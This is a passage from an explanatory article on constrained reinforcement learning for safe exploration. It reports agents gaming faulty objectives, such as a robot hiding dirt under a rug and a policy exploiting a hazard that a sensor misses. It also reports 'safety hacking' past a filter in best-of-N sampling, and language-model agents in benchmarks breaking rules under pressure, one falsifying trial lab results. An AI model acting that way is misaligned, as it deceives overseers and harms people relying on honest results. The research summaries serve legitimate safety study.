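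With OpenAI's code, the 2019 pattern reappears. With the 2023 code, CPO's overshoot shrinks on every task, and PPO-Lagrangian breaks the limit on both Point tasks. In the 2026 results, the two methods differ little except on the first task. The three tests differ in more than code, so the trend across the columns is only suggestive. But the first two CPO columns come from the same study, so a good part of CPO's failure in 2019 probably came from the implementation rather than the method.

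### The comparison on later benchmarks

Ji and colleagues tested the algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. By their published averages, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14 tasks, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met it on 8. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both build on TRPO, so PPO-Lagrangian's lead may come as much from PPO as from the Lagrangian multiplier. On six other tasks, where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, CPO met the cost limit on all six, PPO-Lagrangian on five and TRPO-Lagrangian on four.

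*CSPO* also reports lower costs for CPO than for PPO-Lagrangian on some running tasks. CPO's average cost was 19.6 against 24.3 with a simulated ant, and 18.3 against 25.5 with a humanoid. Its reward was only about 3% lower in both cases.

Tomilin and colleagues, who did not test CPO, found that no method was best at both meeting the limit and earning reward. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of 24 environments, more than any other method, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, a penalty method, had the highest in eight but met the limit in only 71%.

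The Doggo problem has eased somewhat. In the 2023 tests, CPO met the limit on Doggo's goal and box-pushing tasks while earning 30% and 46% of unconstrained PPO's reward, respectively. PPO-Lagrangian earned 5% and 9%. On the button task, all three methods that Ray and colleagues had tested still earned almost no reward. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) presents a newer algorithm that broke the limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on Doggo's goal task, with a return close to that of the best method it was compared with.

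Safe exploration was originally about what happens during training, which final averages leave out. Both of the older approaches still do badly during training. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed near or above the limit for long stretches on four tasks. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung widely and often exceeded the limit. When Ji and colleagues compared the two directly, both oscillated, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the limit. This fits the 2017 result for the Lagrangian method.

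One remedy is to let the multiplier respond to the current excess and how fast the cost is rising, as well as the excess accumulated so far. Engineers call this PID control and use it in devices such as thermostats. The *Case Study* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, shows that PID control markedly reduces PPO-Lagrangian's worst violations.

### Costs that look too low

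*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the violations of the limit during training to a component that CPO and Lagrangian methods share. This component, the cost critic, is a neural network that estimates how much cost will follow from a state. If its estimates are too low, dangerous actions look safe.

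The bias can arise even if the critic's errors average out to zero. Suppose that two actions each have a true cost of 10, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth. The chosen estimate therefore averages 9, although the true cost is 10. The agent then learns from these low estimates, which carries the error back to earlier states. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite bias, in which agents that seek high rewards overestimate them.

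To check whether this happens in practice, Gao and colleagues paused training at various points and compared the critic's estimates with the true cost, which they computed by averaging over 1,000 episodes with the current policy. The critics in both CPO and a Lagrangian method with PID control consistently underestimated cost across several environments. CPO's theoretical bound on violations does not cover this error, because it takes the cost advantages as given.

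Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states the agent has recently visited. When a new state resembles those in memory, MICE adds an extra cost based on the ten closest matches, and it reduces this extra cost when the estimates become too high. Gao and colleagues tested it on four navigation and four running tasks, using six seeds, 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. The bias shrank toward zero, and violations fell substantially while rewards stayed similar or improved.

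Any added cost makes an agent more careful, so a drop in violations alone would not show that underestimation had caused the earlier violations. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the memory with a fixed addition of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate. Rewards fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. They also tried training two critics and using the higher estimate, the reverse of the standard method of using the lower one. This removed part of the bias but left more violations than MICE did. These tests are good evidence that underestimation contributes to violations, but they do not establish what share it causes.

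MICE also resembles the cost shaping of 2017, since both raise the cost of states near danger. The shaping, which Ray and colleagues left out, may therefore have been compensating for underestimates of cost. If so, omitting it could have hurt CPO more than the 2017 ant tests suggest. Rerunning Safety Gym with the original shaping would test this.

### Learning without first doing harm

Even with better estimates, an agent without other information has to encounter hazards to learn about them. Ray and colleagues therefore considered methods with a memory of past data or a model of the environment especially promising.

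Wendl, As and colleagues follow the second route in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, which can come from a simulator or existing data. When a new policy proposes an action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then returning to the cautious policy. If this forecast plus the cost so far in the episode reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. The forecast comes from a learned model of the environment and is higher where the model is uncertain. The agent can try riskier behavior inside the model, where mistakes do no damage.

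In tests on simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym, SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. The theoretical guarantee requires a starting policy that is already safe and a model whose uncertainty estimates are correct.

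All of these methods also need a cost signal that reflects the harm. The simulators provide this signal directly, but Gao and colleagues point out that costs in real applications may be noisy and may misstate how dangerous a state is.

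## Can an agent exploit an imperfect constraint? The argument and the tests, 2019 to 2026

If a cost function leaves out some kind of harm, an agent can stay within its limit and still do that harm. This objection comes from research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its users intend. Alignment researchers already worried about reward functions that look right but reward the wrong behavior, and a cost function is one more thing the designer can get wrong. Ray and colleagues took up the objection in the Safety Gym paper of November 2019, describing it as the concern that constraints might be "simply moving the alignment problem around".

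### Learning the cost from people

Much alignment research tries to avoid handwritten objectives by learning them from human data, such as people's choices between pairs of behaviors. Ray and colleagues reply that the same techniques can learn cost functions, so a designer can use constraints without writing the costs by hand. They consider this point straightforward. They also conjecture that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents will meet those requirements more robustly.

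They support the conjectures with an argument, not an experiment. Learning algorithms usually need less data when they can exploit the structure of a problem, and the division between "do" and "don't" is one such structure. A reward function for assembling one product may be of little use for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for such a general rule, but other costs depend on the task. For example, squeezing hard is a mistake when packing eggs but necessary when kneading dough.

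Later work supports some of this. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn a cost function from a person or program that reviews recorded runs and labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Every state in a segment gets the segment's label, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. If a harmless state next to a hazard appears in three unsafe segments and two safe ones, the method counts it as unsafe. An unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, so the method's only mistakes are safe states counted as unsafe.

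The agent then trains on the learned cost with PPO-Lagrangian. On several Safety-Gymnasium tasks and in driving scenarios, it did about as well as agents that had the true cost. The learned cost also worked for training an agent with a different body from scratch, with no new feedback. This is good evidence that costs can be learned and some evidence that they transfer, although Ray and colleagues' conjecture was about transfer to new tasks, not new bodies.

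Chirra and colleagues also prove that any policy that meets the limit on the learned cost meets the limit on the true cost. But the proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the evaluator never misses a hazard. A missed hazard would be labeled safe in the data, which is the kind of error the objection was about.

### Does the agent learn the goal it was given?

Soon after Safety Gym came out, three researchers argued online about what constraints were for. One was Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (January 15, 2020) lists his first post on the subject, and its *February 2020 Newsletter* (February 23, 2020) lists a second that clarified the first, so both posts appeared within about three months of the Safety Gym paper.

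Hubinger worried that an agent with a goal of its own would explore only as much as serves that goal. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and learns to look for green arrows. In a larger maze it will search efficiently for the arrow, but it has no reason to check whether its designers wanted it to find the arrow or the exit. Hubinger thought that much safe exploration research, including Safety Gym, restrained exploration in useful ways but did not address this problem.

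Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, read Safety Gym differently. He saw constraints as a convenient way to specify an objective without tuning a penalty, and counting violations over all of training as a separate proposal for how to measure exploration. He thought the algorithms were meant to make agents explore better, not less. For example, an agent that has hit a wall and incurred a cost should not forget this and hit the wall again.

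In the discussion of his second post, Hubinger similarly counted constraints as part of the training objective, written in a slightly different form. On this view, constrained optimization is mainly a way to write a better objective, and it is a safe exploration technique only to the extent that it restrains exploration during training.

If that is right, a correct cost function is not enough. Suppose the delivery robot trains in a building where yellow tape surrounds every hazard. A policy that avoids yellow tape gets the same reward and cost as one that avoids hazards, so nothing in training favors the policy the designer wanted. The two policies would behave differently only in a building without tape.

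Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, largely agreed with Hubinger but made two tentative predictions. Hubinger had distinguished exploration within one episode from exploration across episodes, which the training algorithm has to encourage separately. Ray expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear, since people learn without them, and the two kinds of exploration to merge. Hubinger conceded that he had perhaps drawn the distinction too sharply. But he thought merging the two kinds brought back his original problem, because an agent that decides what to explore will by default serve its current goal.

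Ray also expected behavior to range smoothly from wanted to unwanted, with no sharp line around accidents. A robot arm, for example, should not crash into a table, but it should also avoid movements that wear out its joints. He thought it was important to learn such things from little data, and joked that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. Joint wear fits a penalty better than a limit, since it has no obvious threshold of the kind the Safety Gym paper's argument relied on.

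### A hazard the sensor misses

The effect of a wrong cost function is easier to work out than the effect of a wrong learned goal. Suppose the delivery robot from the first section discovers a third route that earns 9 and passes through a hazard its sensor cannot detect.

| Route | Reward | Recorded hazard entries | True hazard entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 0 |
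| New | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The limit is still 0.25 recorded entries per trip. The slow route is no longer worth taking, because the new one also records no entries and earns more. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$ and the new route otherwise, it earns $9 + p$ and records $p$ entries. The best policy within the limit is again $p = 0.25$, which now earns 9.25. It records exactly as many entries as the limit allows, but the robot enters a hazard on every trip, four times as often as the limit was meant to allow.

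Tightening the limit doesn't help. With a limit of zero, or a per-step constraint, the robot takes the new route every time. It then enters a hazard on every trip, but none of these entries are recorded. A fixed penalty on recorded entries also fails, because the robot takes the new route if the penalty is above 1 and the fast route if it is below 1. The fault is in how cost is measured, so a better algorithm would only find the new route sooner.

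The multiplier in a Lagrangian method would also be misleading. The new route earns only 1 less than the fast one, so the multiplier would fall from around 6 to around 1, and avoiding hazards would seem to require giving up less reward than before. The same drop would occur if the robot had found a truly safe route worth 9, so a designer could not tell from the multiplier which of the two had happened.

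The robot can exploit the sensor's blind spot without knowing about it, as long as doing so earns more reward than the alternatives. If the new route earned 3, the robot would never take it, and the faulty sensor would do no harm. But designers add constraints mostly where unsafe behavior earns more reward than safe behavior, so unsafe behavior that the sensor misses is likely to earn more too.

### Safety hacking

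Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, turn this condition into a theorem about language models. They study a common way of using a trained model, in which the system samples $N$ responses to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest score from a learned reward model. They call it safety hacking when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe. The filter applies to each response separately, so the problem does not come from averaging costs.

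For a score $t$, let $\Psi_{\text{safe}}(t)$ be the probability that one sampled response is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $\Psi_{\text{unsafe}}(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe response. The chance of safety hacking approaches 1 as $N$ grows if there are scores $t_N$ such that

$$N\,\Psi_{\text{safe}}(t_N) \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad N\,\Psi_{\text{unsafe}}(t_N) \to \infty.$$

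These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe responses that pass the filter and score above $t_N$. The condition therefore means that unsafe responses eventually displace safe ones at the very top of the ranking.

In the simplest case, 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response that passes. One such sample among $N$ is enough for an unsafe response to be selected, so the chance of safety hacking is at least $1 - 0.99^N$. That is about 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. A more accurate filter only raises the number of samples needed. If the share is one in 10,000, the chance reaches 99% at about 46,000 samples. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors, because the few responses that get selected barely affect the average.

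A small simulation shows the same growth without assuming that every unsafe response outscores every safe one. In the simulation, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the rest are rejected. The unsafe candidates have a lower true reward, but the reward model's errors are five times as large for them, so a few get very high scores. The share of returned candidates that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the candidates that pass keeps this share near its starting level, so the increase comes from the ranking.

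That comparison suggests ranking less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues propose a method that favors high-scoring responses without always taking the top one, and they prove a bound on safety hacking that does not grow with $N$. Suppose that 1% of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe, and that the responses the method returns are on average twice as likely as under a random choice. The chance of returning an unsafe response is then at most about 11%. But the method cannot identify which responses the filter wrongly let through, so it limits the damage from the filter's mistakes without correcting them.

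Safety hacking increased much less in real language models than in the simulation. Wachi and colleagues used 893 prompts, mostly requests for harmful content, from three safety test sets. They sampled 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier. They used a different classifier, from the HarmBench test set, to determine which responses were actually unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256.

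With another reward model, Skywork, the rate fell to 6.8%. The responses, the filter and the safety labels were the same, so the whole difference comes from how the two reward models rank responses. More search can therefore make the outcome safer if the reward model ranks safe responses higher, but there is no guarantee that it will keep doing so with more samples. In the Skywork test, the remedy had a rate of 8.7%, which was worse than taking the top response.

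These results come from selecting among finished responses, whereas constrained training shifts the policy itself toward whatever scores well. Wachi and colleagues suspect that search methods using earlier scores to steer later outputs could amplify the filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they did not test this. They also measured safety with another imperfect classifier, so some of the safety hacking they recorded may be disagreement between the two classifiers.

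### A robot that hides the dirt

A constraint can also correct a faulty reward, if its cost function covers what the reward gets wrong. Osei (2026) built a small test of this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot is supposed to carry dirt to a bin from four dirty cells in a 25-cell grid. Its reward comes from a simple sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. Covering dirt with a rug earns the same reward as removing it and takes less work. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

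An agent trained on the sensor's reward alone covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered and a cost of 1 for any dirt the robot was still carrying when the episode ended. The agent trained with these costs covered no patches and delivered two of the four units. It never received the true reward during training.

The cost works so well here because it measures the sensor's error exactly. Every patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and never delivered. Over an episode, therefore,

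$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

If the total cost could never exceed $K$, the robot would always deliver at least the sensor gain minus $K$. With $K = 0$, every improvement the sensor recorded would be real.

Osei tested a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost rather than such a cap, so the experiment did not use a constraint in the CMDP sense. The equation also shows that some of the faulty behavior survived. The second agent's sensor gain was 3 and it delivered two units, which leaves a cost of 1. Since it covered nothing, it must have picked up a third unit and failed to deliver it.

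The two agents differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back toward the first agent's despite the penalty. The improvement therefore depended on the demonstrations. Both agents trained and ran on a single layout.

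The larger limitation is that Osei knew both ways of fooling the sensor and wrote the cost to match them. If the robot could also block the sensor, the equation would no longer hold and the cost would not account for the blocking. Singha (2026) makes the general point in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a faulty reward.

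### Language models under pressure

Two benchmarks test whether language-model agents break rules that stand in the way of a task. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 scenarios with a performance target. In one, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but found only 30 eligible, and it falsified the laboratory results of 25 others. A panel of language models judged the runs. The rate of deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20 and was at least 25% for nine of the 12 models. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models 97 office scenarios in which finishing the task meant breaking a rule. Instructions and reminders to finish the job raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule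 was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated the same rule directly. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under this pressure, the rule's text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool, so the agents had rarely missed it. The rules in both benchmarks were instructions that the agents read, not constraints in their training, so the results are evidence about how well models follow instructions under pressure and do not test constrained optimization.
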